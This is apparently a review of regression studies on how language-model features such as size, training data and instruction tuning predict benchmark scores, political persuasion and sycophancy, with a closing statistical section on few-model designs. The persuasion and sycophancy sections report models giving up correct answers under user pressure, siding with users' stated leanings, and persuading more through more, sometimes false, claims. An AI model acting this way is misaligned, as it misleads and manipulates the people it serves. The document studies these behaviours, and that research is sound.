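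Other researchers have dealt with this by leaving out whole families. *ModelLens* (2026), which describes a system for recommending models, notes that random hold-outs only test predictions within the population the training models come from, and adds a test that removes every result from the held-out families. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) predicts a model's full benchmark score from a tenth of the questions. Its best method still came first when families were left out one at a time, including a group of nearly 60 Qwen models, though some rivals came close. Liu and colleagues published their data, so anyone could run the same check on their results.

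### Code, web text and architecture

Trees have no coefficients, so Liu and colleagues used Shapley values, which divide each prediction into contributions from the individual features. Size and training tokens contributed heavily on every benchmark. The share of code in the training data was the most important feature unrelated to scale. Above about 20 to 25% code, the trees predicted higher scores on HumanEval and lower scores on language benchmarks such as Lambada. Liu and colleagues suggest 15 to 25% code as a compromise, and about 8% for language tasks alone.

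Much of the information about code-heavy training probably comes from two sources, the CodeGen family of programming models and five of the researchers' own 220-million-parameter models, whose training data ranged from 0 to 100% code. The estimated effect of code could therefore partly reflect other peculiarities of these models.

Liu and colleagues tested the finding more directly by training new 460-million-parameter models that differed only in their data mix. They measured loss, where lower is better.

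| Share of code | Lambada | Winogrande (resolving pronouns) | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.406 | 3.944 | 1.533 |
| 20% | 3.419 | 3.989 | 1.350 |
| 25% | 3.426 | 3.966 | 1.331 |
| 30% | 3.426 | 3.967 | 1.331 |

Most of the improvement on HumanEval came between 10% and 20% code, and there was none beyond 25%, which fits the prediction well. The language losses were lowest at 10%, but they differ by only about 1% across mixes, and the paper reports a single result for each mix, so there is no way to tell how much of the difference is noise. No mix had less than 10% code, so the runs could not test the suggested optimum of 8%. Each run also stopped after 10 billion tokens, a tenth of the length of its training schedule.

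The second prediction was that more web text makes models less truthful. In the regression, models whose generated text looked more like web pages scored lower on TruthfulQA. In the new runs, accuracy fell from 28.9% with 30% web text to 28.4% with 50% and 28.0% with 90%, a total drop of about seven of the 817 questions. The other measure, a loss that compares the probabilities a model gives to the best true answer and the best false one, only partly fit the prediction because it was lowest at 50% web text (0.234, against 0.236 at 30% and 0.246 at 90%). These runs are weak evidence for or against the prediction.

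Architectural choices unrelated to scale had small effects. Liu and colleagues worried about publication bias here, since developers are more likely to release a model with a new design if it does well. For each design and benchmark, they estimated how much better models with that design scored than the others, after adjusting for size and tokens. They then regressed these estimates on their standard errors. If noisier estimates tend to be larger, the regression's value at a standard error of zero gives an effect corrected for this bias.

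| Design | Corrected effect in points, with 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Rotary embeddings (a way to represent word order) | 1.5 [0.9, 2.2] |
| RMSNorm (a simple way to rescale signals between layers) | 2.3 [0.9, 3.8] |
| Grouped-query attention (a memory-saving form of attention) | 3.4 [0.6, 6.3] |

Each of these figures combines about six benchmarks on the same models, so the intervals give little information about how the effect would vary with other models. The researchers acknowledge that the check also cannot detect designs that failed and never became public. All three designs are also more common in newer models, which have improved in many other ways.

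*From Parameters to Performance* (2025) studies about 6,000 models with scores and reports that the number of layers is important. This is compatible with Liu and colleagues' result, because larger models usually have more layers and they count such features as part of scale.

### Training tokens and instruction tuning

Liu and colleagues studied only base models, while Trott and colleagues included both base and instruction-tuned models in their false-belief study. Trott's team tested 41 models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5 families on 192 passages, which were 16 versions of each of 12 scenarios. The average model was right 56.4% of the time and the best 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people.

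The regression on size, training tokens and instruction tuning accounted for 44% of the variation between models (R² = 0.44), and only size was significant. The researchers also tested seven other models separately, most with about 70 billion parameters. None did better than the much smaller model that scored highest in the main sample.

Training tokens had no significant effect, but this is weak evidence that they don't matter. Models in the same family usually train on similar amounts of text, so the coefficient mostly compares five families that also differ in many other ways. The result for instruction tuning depends partly on the prompt. In the main test, all models had to complete a sentence. When the researchers instead posed the task as a question to the 21 tuned models, using the chat format from their training, average accuracy rose from 59.4% to 62%.

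The regression has no family term, even though the researchers' comparison of response patterns shows strong clustering by family. Pythia contributes many small models and no instruction-tuned ones. If Pythia models did worse than other models of the same size, the size coefficient would absorb some of that difference. A family intercept would help show whether larger models also do better within families. Trott and colleagues limit their claims to the models they tested, because it is unclear what a representative sample of language models would look like.

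### Regressing an ability instead of a score

A benchmark score depends on the benchmark as well as on the model. For instance, a model that guesses at random gets 25% on a test with four options. Some researchers therefore use several benchmarks to estimate underlying abilities, and relate those abilities to model features. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, do both in one step. The abilities of model m in family f are

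$$\theta_m = \alpha_f + \beta^{\top} x_m$$

where α is the family's own level (a random intercept for each ability) and x contains the logarithm of size, the logarithm of training tokens and the product of the two. The expected score on benchmark j is

$$\mu_{mj} = \gamma_j + \frac{1-\gamma_j}{1+\exp(-\lambda_j^{\top}\theta_m - b_j)}$$

Here γ is the score from guessing, λ measures how strongly the benchmark depends on each ability, and b is higher for easier benchmarks. The data come from two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models. They include 168 models in 75 families from the first version and 216 models in 146 families from the second. Cai and colleagues chose four abilities and tied each to one benchmark. The table gives the coefficients, with standard errors in brackets.

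| Ability | Benchmark | Log size | Log tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | MATH | 0.432 (0.065) | 0.774 (0.101) |
| Instruction following | IFEval | 0.190 (0.054) | 0.324 (0.087) |
| Common sense | HellaSwag | 0.840 (0.055) | 0.384 (0.085) |
| Logic and language | BIG-Bench Hard | 0.656 (0.079) | 0.445 (0.115) |

Ability is measured in standard deviations of the family levels. Mathematics is more strongly related to training tokens than to model size, while common sense is more strongly related to size. Because the regression includes the product of log size and log tokens, each coefficient strictly applies only where the other logarithm is zero, but the product had little effect except on instruction following.

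This is a better way to handle families than leaving them out. However, Cai and colleagues count Llama 3 and its instruction-tuned version as two unrelated families, which overstates the number of independent groups. Families in the second leaderboard average only 1.5 models, which leaves little to compare within them. The equation also has no term for a single model's deviation, so its standard errors may be too small, as in the *INCLUDE-2.0* regression.

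Cai and colleagues also tested predictions for six withheld models, including Qwen 2 72B. Nearly all the 95% prediction intervals contained the actual score. The training data included smaller models from the same families, so this tests predictions for new sizes in known families.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) uses a much larger sample of 4,395 models from the second leaderboard, with 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. Size is the only model feature in the regression, which has no term for model family, although the whole leaderboard covers just 64 architectures. Including size improved two standard measures that balance fit against complexity, but slightly worsened the measures of fit alone.

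Kearns argues that the "general ability" other researchers found in benchmark scores is a stand-in for model size. In an analysis without size, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks share. In the final version, which included size, the largest factor accounted for only 41%. But Kearns had also transformed the scores to allow for guessing and for an S-shaped relation with ability. With that transformation and without size, the largest factor again accounted for 41%, so the transformation seems to have split up the general factor, and adding size made little difference.

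The new method also predicted scores on held-out tasks with a lower average error than an approach based on the observational scaling laws of Ruan and colleagues (1.16 against 1.47). The difference was not significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single task.

In an early study from 2023, Burnell and colleagues extracted three abilities from the scores of 29 models. All three rose with model size and none had a clear relation to training tokens, but they noted that the sample was small and the fit was poor.

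### Comparing the results

All of these studies found that larger models tend to score higher, but some of this agreement comes from testing the same models again. Liu and colleagues, Cai and colleagues, and Kearns all used scores from the Open LLM Leaderboard, and four of the five model families in the false-belief study also appear in the sample of 92 models.

The results for training tokens differ at least partly because the studies' samples differ. Cai and colleagues had many families with different amounts of training data, while Trott and colleagues had five. The studies barely overlap on instruction tuning. Liu and colleagues excluded tuned models, and Cai and colleagues included the effect of tuning in the family levels instead of giving it a separate coefficient. In the one comparison they show, between Yi 1.5 and its chat version, the chat models were clearly better at following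 instructions and about equal in the other abilities.

The effect sizes cannot be compared directly. Trott and colleagues report a change in accuracy, and Cai and colleagues report a change in ability, measured in standard deviations. Liu and colleagues report a 3 to 28% reduction in prediction error, which does not show how much a score would change with any particular feature.

None of these regressions includes release date, which may matter a great deal. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor behind benchmark scores. Adjusting for date reduced that factor's share of the common variation by 14.9 percentage points when the researchers counted each configuration of a model separately, and by 24.1 points when they counted each base model once. Only the second reduction passed the study's preset threshold. *Is there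 "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) includes separate terms for release period and developer alongside training compute. This makes the comparison fairer, but newer models also tend to use more compute, so the effects of release period and compute are still hard to separate.

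## Which model features predict persuasion and sycophancy?

Most behaviours, unlike benchmarks, have no answer key. Measuring persuasion requires people whose opinions might change, and measuring sycophancy requires deciding which kinds of agreement are a fault. These decisions affect the results, and the findings on model size and tuning agree less than they do for benchmark scores.

### Persuasive messages

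*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested political arguments written by 24 models on 25,982 people in the United States. Twenty-two of the models were open, with 70 million to 72 billion parameters, and came from the Pythia, Qwen 1.5, Llama 2, Yi and Falcon families. The other two were GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, whose developers do not disclose their size. The researchers tuned all the open base models on the same 10,000 examples, so that differences in instruction tuning would not be mistaken for an effect of size.

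Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten issues, such as border restrictions and assisted suicide, for a total of 720 messages. Most participants read one message, and a control group read none. Everyone then rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100. A message's effect is the difference in agreement between its readers and the control group. The 14 smallest models shared a quarter of the readers, or about 350 people per model and 12 per message. Each of the four largest models had about 2,400 readers.

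The main analysis is a random-effects meta-analysis, meaning a regression whose data points are themselves estimates with known standard errors. For message k, written by model m about issue i, it is

$$d_k = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_m + w_k + u_m + q_i + s_i x_m + e_k$$

Here d is the estimated effect of the message in percentage points, and x is the natural logarithm of model size, centred on its average. The message, the model and the issue each have a random intercept (w, u and q), and each issue also has its own slope for model size (s). The error from having a limited number of readers is e.

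| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a message from a model of average size | 5.77 | 4.07 to 7.48 |
| Change per unit of log size | 1.26 | 0.65 to 1.87 |
| Standard deviation between messages | 3.42 | 2.86 to 3.98 |
| Standard deviation between models of the same size | 0.98 | 0.11 to 1.77 |
| Standard deviation between issues | 2.32 | 1.21 to 4.41 |
| Standard deviation of the size slope between issues | 0.87 | 0.52 to 1.56 |

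One unit of natural log is a 2.7-fold increase in size. Unlike the regression in *INCLUDE-2.0*, this one has an intercept for each model, so the interval around 1.26 allows for differences between models of the same size. These differences look small, but the estimate is imprecise because the messages vary a lot. Even with 30 messages per model, a model's average has a standard error of about 0.6 points.

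The preprint *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) found that model size mattered more on some issues than on others. The slope for size is 0.39 on an issue one standard deviation below the average slope and 2.13 on an issue one standard deviation above it. Size made little difference on affirmative action and a larger one on veterans' healthcare. But people were also easier to persuade about veterans' healthcare in general, so the effect of size might be similar as a proportion of the total effect.

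The size effect remained when the researchers added an indicator for each model family, which limits the comparison to models within a family. If each of the two closed models counts as its own family, neither affects this estimate, so it doesn't depend on the 300 billion parameters that the main analysis had to assume for each. The effect also remained when the researchers assumed larger sizes and when they excluded the smallest model, Pythia-70M, which often wrote incoherent messages.

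The size coefficient shrank towards zero and was no longer significant after one other adjustment, for "task completion". The researchers scored each message out of 3 on whether it was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Models that averaged 2 or less persuaded nobody. Larger models may therefore have persuaded more people mainly because they more reliably wrote a coherent argument for the right side. The two closed models already had perfect scores, so they could not improve on this measure. In the preprint, the researchers wrote that task completion "appears to account for" the advantage of larger models. The published version only calls it a potential mediator, since the design can't establish that it is the cause.

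The predicted gain from a much larger model depends greatly on the assumed curve, even among curves that fit existing models almost equally well. The researchers fitted several curves and tested each on models left out of the fit. A log-logistic curve, which levels off, had an average error of 1.40 points, compared with 1.47 for a log-linear curve and 1.51 for a power law. Going from 300 billion to 30 trillion parameters would add about 1.25 points under the log-logistic curve and perhaps as much as 5 under the power law.

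### Persuasive conversations

That study held instruction tuning constant, so it could show little about the effect of tuning. A pilot found no significant difference between four tuned versions of one 7-billion-parameter model. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) then studied tuning and scale together. In three experiments, 76,977 people in the United Kingdom each discussed politics with one of 19 models, for seven turns on average.

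The researchers estimated each model's effect against a control group, then regressed these estimates on the base-10 logarithm of training compute. They included a separate constant for each experiment so that the slope depends only on comparisons between models in the same experiment. They had tuned some of the open models themselves, all on the same ordinary conversations, while the other models had been tuned by their developers.

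| Models | Points gained per tenfold increase in compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Tuned by the researchers | 1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Tuned by their developers | 0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |

The 1.26 from the message study is per unit of natural-log parameter count, which is a different unit from the one used for these figures. Where tuning was the same, models with more compute were more persuasive. Among the developer-tuned models, the slope is too uncertain to interpret alone, since its interval runs from a clear loss to a gain as large as in the other group. But a direct test found that the two slopes differed by 1.41 points (0.13 to 2.76).

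The regression has no term for model family, although the researcher-tuned models come only from Qwen 1.5 and the Llama 3 generation. In the first experiment, the two Llama models with the most compute used about 5 and 28 times as much as the largest Qwen model. At the top of the compute range, it is therefore hard to separate the effect of compute from the effect of being a Llama model.

Model size isn't the main driver of persuasion, according to *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), the University of Oxford's announcement of a study published in *Science* in December 2025. The best-known evidence for this is a comparison of two versions of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, a larger gain than the 1.59 points predicted for ten times the compute. The researchers assume that the versions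 differ only in post-training, meaning everything done after pretraining, but outsiders can't check this. They also compare the difference between one pair of models with an average slope for compute. The experiment has enough participants to show that the two versions differ, but a single pair can't show how much persuasiveness typically changes with tuning.

A more direct test used a reward model, a second model trained to predict which reply would change someone's mind, to choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. With two Llama 3.1 models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 points on average and brought the 8-billion-parameter version roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Participants were randomly assigned to get the selected replies, so this is strong evidence of an effect in those two models. Across the developer-tuned models, the gain averaged only 0.63 points. Training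 on earlier successful conversations gave no significant gain (0.26 points).

More persuasive models tended to make more checkable claims. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion across all conditions, and 75% among developer-tuned models. Some of the claims were false, and the newer GPT-4o's share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower than the older version's.

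In an earlier study, an instruction to use facts and evidence raised persuasion by 2.29 points over a plain instruction to persuade. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) reused this instruction in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, which reports two experiments with 19,145 participants and seven newer models. In the first experiment, the instruction made little difference with Claude Sonnet 4 (19.2 points against 18.5) and lowered GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7. They measured the share of people who supported a policy, so the sizes of these effects are not comparable with the earlier figures, but the instruction's effect did change direction with GPT-4.1. Before applying a prompt's average effect to a new model, researchers need to estimate it with a random slope for models, which allows the effect to differ between models.

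Chen and colleagues also found that Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. The developer alone can't explain this, because the models differ in size, data, tuning and much else, and four developers are too few to separate these effects. Pooling published studies also yields few data points. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) regressed effects on the model, the conversation design and the subject area together. The regression accounted for 82% of the variation between studies, but it fitted only 12 effects, and the paper advises caution about the comparisons.

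### Giving up a correct answer

De Marez and colleagues test factual sycophancy, which they distinguish from opinion sycophancy, where some agreement may be what the user wants. Their 56 models come from the OLMo 2, Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2 families.

They tested 13 kinds of added message, eight of which endorsed the false answer. The table gives the share of correct answers that changed to the false one, averaged over models and questions.

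| Added message | Answers changed (%) |
|---|---|
| An expert endorses the false answer | 55 |
| The user is very sure of it | 47 |
| A random person endorses it | 46 |
| The user is fairly sure of it | 34 |
| The user offers a reward for it | 33 |
| The user is somewhat unsure of it | 24 |
| Most people endorse it | 21 |
| The user is very unsure of it | 17 |
| Five controls that endorse no answer | under 1 |

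Some control messages said only that the user was a professor, or offered a reward without endorsing an answer. Models hardly reacted to these, so they were responding to the endorsement of an answer rather than to status or money alone. The messages also ranked in a similar order across models.

For the regression, De Marez and colleagues gave each model one score, its rate of giving in to whichever message worked best on it. In simplified notation, the equation is

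$$\text{logit}(r_m) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log s_m + a_m + c_m \log s_m + f_m + \varepsilon_m$$

where r is this worst-case rate and s the parameter count. The term a is a constant for the stage of tuning, c lets the size slope differ between stages, and f is a family indicator. As in the false-belief study by Trott and colleagues, the residual ε includes each model's own deviation.

The researchers estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeats an analysis on thousands of samples drawn at random, with replacement, from the original data. The median R² was 0.59, with a 95% interval of 0.39 to 0.78, compared with 0.48 in the actual sample. The median is probably higher because a redrawn sample of 56 contains only about 36 different models, and the regression can fit fewer models more closely. As written, the equation has 12 coefficients besides the intercept, and 12 columns of random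 numbers would give an R² of about 0.22 with 56 models. The usual adjustment for this lowers the sample's R² from 0.48 to about 0.33.

They then divided the explained variation among the predictors by adding these in every possible order and averaging how much each one raised R². Size and its interaction with tuning together accounted for 0.63 of the explained variation (0.42 to 0.78). The researchers report the two together because the data don't allow a reliable split between them. The effect of tuning that is the same at every size accounted for 0.15.

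The interaction appears in the 23 pairs of base and tuned models that match in family and size. The tuned model was more robust in 17 pairs. Of the six exceptions, five had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the other was Qwen 3 14B. Among pairs below 7 billion parameters, the worst-case rate rose by a median of 42 percentage points where tuning made the model worse and fell by a median of 9 points where tuning helped.

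To find out why, the researchers looked at the probabilities behind the answers. The truth margin is the log-probability of the true answer minus that of the false one under a neutral prompt. The added message shifts the margin, and the answer changes if this push is larger than the margin:

$$S_0 > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad S_0 + \Delta S < 0$$

Here S₀ is the truth margin and ΔS is the shift. Suppose a base model has a margin of 2 and its tuned version has a margin of 5. A message that shifts both margins by −3 changes the base model's answer, because its margin falls to −1, but the tuned version keeps its answer with a margin of 2.

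Tuning mainly increased the truth margin, by a median of 10.75 logits. Because tuned models produce more extreme probabilities, the researchers also measured the gain in units of each model's own spread of margins, where it was 1.10 standard deviations. In these units, the difference in sensitivity to pressure was only 0.15 and was indistinguishable from zero. Tuned models thus seem to favour correct answers more strongly, but are apparently no less sensitive to pressure relative to their own confidence.

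Among tuned models, larger ones gave in to pressure less often, even on answers they held about as firmly, relative to their other answers, as smaller models did. In base models, the rate of giving in had no clear relation to size, because larger models had bigger margins but were also slightly more sensitive to pressure. A study could therefore find a large effect of size or none, depending on whether it tested tuned or base models.

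### More questions or more models?

Across all the matched pairs, tuning reduced the rate of giving in by 7.0 points, from 23.3% to 16.3%. The uncertainty around this reduction depends on what the bootstrap resamples.

| Pressure | Change with tuning (points) | 95% interval when questions are redrawn | Clear of zero when model pairs are redrawn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −7.0 | −8.9 to −5.2 | no |
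| User's stated belief | −9.1 | −11.2 to −7.2 | yes |
| Authority | −6.3 | −8.4 to −4.2 | no |
| Reward | −0.7 | −3.4 to +1.9 | no |

The software redraws the questions by picking 87 at random, with replacement, and recalculating the benefit across all 23 model pairs. The resulting interval shows how the benefit might vary with other questions and the same models. The software redraws the pairs by picking 23 in the same way. Some of these samples contain more of the small models that tuning made worse, which shrinks or eliminates the average benefit. The overall benefit therefore might not hold for other models.

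The study reports no interval for the overall benefit when pairs are redrawn, but a rough calculation shows that it could include zero even with little disagreement between pairs. If every pair counted equally and their effects had a standard deviation of 17 points, the standard error would be 17/√23 ≈ 3.5 and the interval would run from about −14 to just above zero. Asking more questions would barely narrow it.

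The 7.0-point figure may also give more weight to the larger models. An observation enters the comparison only if both models in the pair preferred the true answer without pressure. On average, a pair contributed about 156 of the 435 possible combinations of a question and a false answer. Small models know less, so their pairs probably contributed fewer, and tuning did harm most often in those pairs. A buyer choosing among these particular models can rely on the result for each pair, but a general answer about whether instruction tuning reduces sycophancy needs to account for model size.

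### Other measures of sycophancy

The effect of tuning can reverse when the user objects after the model has answered. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* compares such objections with claims made in the prompt, using models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Base models already deferred to claims in the prompt, and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source. But when the user replied that an answer seemed wrong, base models mostly kept it, while every tuned version dropped correct answers more often than its base. This result held across several sets of questions, though the 13 versions descend from only four base models. Tuning had helped models of this size in De Marez and colleagues' matched pairs, where the pressure came in the same prompt as the question.

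Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, studied everyday advice questions that have no correct answer. They asked 17 models from five families whether each of 600 topics was good or bad, 30 times per topic, and kept the topics on which a model gave the same verdict at least 80% of the time. In a new conversation, a user then stated the opposite preference without giving a reason. A response counted as sycophantic if the model switched its verdict to match the user's preference.

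Sycophancy rates ranged from 5.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 55.7% for Mistral 7B. All eight closed models were at or below 17.5%, but only two of the nine open models were. More capable models, as measured by LMArena scores based on users' votes, tended to be less sycophantic. That correlation covers only 12 models, because five had no score, and it isn't adjusted for model family. The open models are also mostly older and smaller than the closed ones, so capability is confounded with age, size and developer in this sample.

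Comparisons within families are less consistent. In the Mistral family, the rate fell from 55.7% at 7 billion parameters to 47.3% at 12 billion and 16.0% at 24 billion. In Gemma 2, it fell from 51.7% at 2 billion to 8.1% at 9 billion, but the family average of 30% implies that the 27-billion-parameter model had a rate of about 30%. Three models are too few to show whether the higher rate at 27 billion is peculiar to one release.

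Jiang and colleagues argue that a stated preference adds no relevant information, so a reversal can only be sycophancy. This is debatable for personal choices, where what someone enjoys may be a good reason to change the advice. The differences between topics somewhat support this objection, since models reversed themselves in 39% of responses about education and 32% about relationships, but only 7% about the environment.

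Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, looked for a trend in sycophancy over time in 102 models from 17 companies. Each model received 60 opening messages from users who faced a decision, such as how to invest or how much money to give away, and said which way they were leaning. Another model counted the arguments in each reply. Sycophancy was the share that supported the user's leaning. All 102 models gave more supporting than opposing arguments.

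Since 2024, this share has changed by −0.24 percentage points a year (p = 0.77). The p-value implies an interval of roughly −1.8 to +1.4 points a year, so the data rule out a steep average rise on this measure. The scoring method makes the trend less certain. In 26.9% of cases the rater found no arguments on either side, and the researchers entered 50%, which pulls scores together and can flatten a real trend. They also had to switch to a newer rater for models added after April 2026, so any difference between the raters could look like a change in the newest models. In a separate check on three models, more reasoning before the reply changed the share by only a few points, in no consistent direction.

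### How the studies can all be right

Conlon and Schwardmann found no fall in sycophancy over time, although we would expect one if capable models are less sycophantic and newer models are more capable. However, they measured sycophancy differently from Jiang and colleagues. If a model tells a user that a plan is bad but lists more points for it than against it, Jiang and colleagues would count the response as standing firm, while Conlon and Schwardmann would count it as sycophancy. Better models might get better at holding a position but dwell just as much on what the user wants to hear.

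The effect of model size on sycophancy may also differ between facts and opinions, with opposite results for each. Larger models usually know the answers to factual questions better, and De Marez and colleagues found that this knowledge protects them. Opinion questions have no correct answer for a model to rely on. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Wei and colleagues found that agreement with users' views grew with size in Google's PaLM models, and that instruction tuning increased it further.

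De Marez and colleagues' regression uses only the questions that each model knew, so large models are tested under pressure on obscure facts that are left out for small ones. If models abandon obscure facts more easily, this makes the benefit of size look smaller than it would if every model were tested on the same questions.

The range of models limits what a study can find. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.96 between size and sycophancy, but among only six small models that read images as well as text. A trend over release dates mixes large and small models that came out in the same month, so sycophancy could fall with size while the yearly average stays level. Jiang and colleagues' sample and Conlon and Schwardmann's both include GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Running both tests on one full set of models would show how much of their disagreement comes from the measure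 and how much from the sample.

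## What goes wrong when there are few models?

Many of the studies described so far have fewer than 60 models, and some have fewer than 20, though they often have hundreds or thousands of answers from each model. Those extra answers do little to reduce the standard error for a model feature.

### Deriving the standard error

Suppose M unrelated models each answer the same n items. Averaging a model's answers gives it one score:

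$$\bar{y}_m = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_m + u_m + \bar{\varepsilon}_m$$

As before, x is the feature and u is the model's own deviation. The last term is the average noise in the model's n answers. Item difficulty cancels out because every model answers the same items, so the variance of the scores around the line is σ_u² + σ_ε²/n.

The estimated slope is a weighted sum of the scores:

$$\hat\beta_1 = \frac{\sum_m (x_m-\bar{x})\,\bar{y}_m}{\sum_m (x_m-\bar{x})^2}$$

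The smallest and largest models get the most weight, and a model of average size gets none. Because the models are unrelated, the variances of the terms in this sum simply add up. Taking the square root of the total gives

$$SE(\hat\beta_1) = \frac{\sqrt{\sigma_u^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2/n}}{\sqrt{\sum_m (x_m-\bar{x})^2}}$$

More items shrink only the second part of the numerator, while more models increase the denominator.

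Suppose 12 models each answer 1,000 yes-or-no items and score near 50%. A single answer then has a standard deviation of 50 points, so the noise variance of each model's score is 2,500/1,000 = 2.5. Suppose also that models of the same size differ with a standard deviation of 5 points, a variance of 25. The numerator of the slope's standard error is then √(25 + 2.5), or 5.2. If the base-10 logarithm of size has a standard deviation of 0.6, the denominator is √(11 × 0.36), or 2.0. The standard error is therefore 2.6 points per tenfold increase in size.

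| Study | Standard error (points per tenfold size) |
|---|---|
| 12 models, 1,000 items each | 2.6 |
| The same data, treated as 12,000 independent answers | 0.8 |
| 12 models, 100 items each | 3.6 |
| 12 models, unlimited items | 2.5 |
| 48 models, 1,000 items each | 1.3 |
| 48 models, 250 items each | 1.4 |

Spreading the same 12,000 answers over 48 models instead of 12 nearly halves the standard error.

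The standard error of 0.8 comes from leaving out the random intercept for each model. It makes any slope more than about 1.6 points from zero count as significant. But the slope's true standard error across samples of 12 models is 2.6, so even if size made no difference, about 55% of such studies would report a significant effect.

### The design effect

Survey statisticians describe the same gap with the **intraclass correlation**, which is the share of the variance that lies between groups. Here the groups are models, and the intraclass correlation is 25/2,500, or 0.01. The **design effect** is the factor by which grouping inflates the variance of an estimate:

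$$1 + (n-1)\rho$$

where ρ is the intraclass correlation and n the number of answers per model. With 1,000 answers, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.01, or about 11. The correct standard error is √11 = 3.3 times the naive one, which takes 0.8 to 2.6. For estimating the effect of size, the 12,000 answers are worth about 1,100 independent ones.

An intraclass correlation of 0.01 can be ignored with five answers per model, but not with many. School data usually have a higher correlation and much smaller groups. Browne and Draper (2006), in *A comparison of Bayesian and likelihood-based methods for fitting multilevel models*, describe mathematics scores among London pupils with an intraclass correlation of 0.12 within schools. Accounting for the grouping by school raised the standard error of the average score from 0.22 to 0.43.

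The full design effect applies to features that are constant within a model, such as its size, but not to item features, such as the kind of pressure in a prompt, because those are compared within each model. Having few models is still a problem if the effect of the pressure differs between them.

### What else goes wrong with few groups

The calculation above assumed a known between-model standard deviation of 5 points. A real study has to estimate it from the scatter of 12 scores around a line. If the estimate is 5, a 95% interval for the true value runs from about 3.3 to 9.1 points, which puts the standard error of the size coefficient between 1.8 and 4.6. Hackenburg and colleagues' estimate from 24 models in the persuasion study was similarly uncertain.

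The estimate can also be exactly zero. The software in effect takes the observed scatter between models and subtracts the amount expected from noise in the answers. When the observed scatter happens to be small, the result is negative, and most software reports zero. In the 12-model example, this would happen in about 11% of studies with 100 items per model, and almost never with 1,000. When the estimate is zero, the regression gives the same results as one without a model intercept, and the standard error drops from the correct 3.6 to about 2.5. *Comparison of Prior Setting Methods for Multilevel Model Effect Estimation* describes an earlier simulation by Korendijk and colleagues that produced negative variance estimates with 10 groups and an intraclass correlation of 0.05.

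A further error comes from the number that turns a standard error into a confidence interval. The usual 1.96 comes from the normal distribution and is right only if the standard error is known. When the data also have to supply the standard error, the t-distribution is the right one, and it has wider tails. Its shape depends on the **degrees of freedom**, which are roughly the number of independent pieces of information left for estimating the scatter. For a model feature, a simple rule is

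$$\text{degrees of freedom} = M - l - 1$$

where l is the number of model features in the regression. Twelve models and one feature leave 10 degrees of freedom and a critical value of 2.23. The interval then extends 5.9 points to either side of the estimate instead of 5.2.

Each additional feature uses a degree of freedom. With five features, 12 models leave only six degrees of freedom, and the critical value rises to 2.45. Five columns of random numbers would also explain about 45% of the variation between 12 models. Correlated features make the estimates even less precise. If log size and log training tokens have a correlation of 0.8, including both raises the standard error for size from 2.6 to 4.4.

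### Simulations with countries

Political scientists and sociologists often face this problem when they survey thousands of respondents in only 15 to 30 countries and want to know how a feature of the country, such as its spending on childcare, affects people's answers. Countries correspond to models, and respondents to items. To find out how many countries a study needs, researchers simulate data with a known effect and count how often the 95% interval excludes it, which should happen 5% of the time.

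In *How Many Countries for Multilevel Modeling?*, Stegmueller (2013) simulated between 5 and 30 countries with 500 people each. He found that with few countries, maximum likelihood estimates of country effects were biased and their confidence intervals were much too narrow. He recommended Bayesian methods instead.

Bryan and Jenkins (2016), in *Multilevel Modelling of Country Effects*, based their simulated data on a European survey of women's employment to make them more realistic. They varied the number of countries from 5 to 100, with 1,000 people in each. They used linear regression to analyse hours of work and logistic regression to analyse whether a woman was in the labour force.

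| Result | Linear | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| Underestimate of the variation between countries, with 5 countries | 8% | over 30% |
| Countries needed to bring this underestimate below 5% | under 20 | 30 |
| Countries needed for intervals for a country feature to miss at most about 6% of the time | 20 | 40 |

Intervals for the between-country variation were worse. In the logistic regression, they missed the true value about 10% of the time with 30 countries and about 7% with 100. Estimates for features of individual people were reliable even with few countries, as long as those features had the same effect in every country. Bryan and Jenkins suggest at least 25 countries for linear regressions and 30 for logistic ones, and more for complicated regressions, but warn that no single minimum suits every case.

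Elff, Heisig and colleagues (2021), in *Multilevel Analysis with Few Clusters*, reanalysed Stegmueller's simulation and reached a more optimistic conclusion. The coefficients had seemed biased because Stegmueller started the random number generator from the same seed, 12345, in every condition, so the same chance deviations recurred and looked like a pattern. With a different seed for each condition, the pattern disappeared. Statistical theory also shows that the average effects in a linear mixed-effects regression are unbiased however few groups there are. A small sample of models therefore makes the estimated effect of model size imprecise, but not biased.

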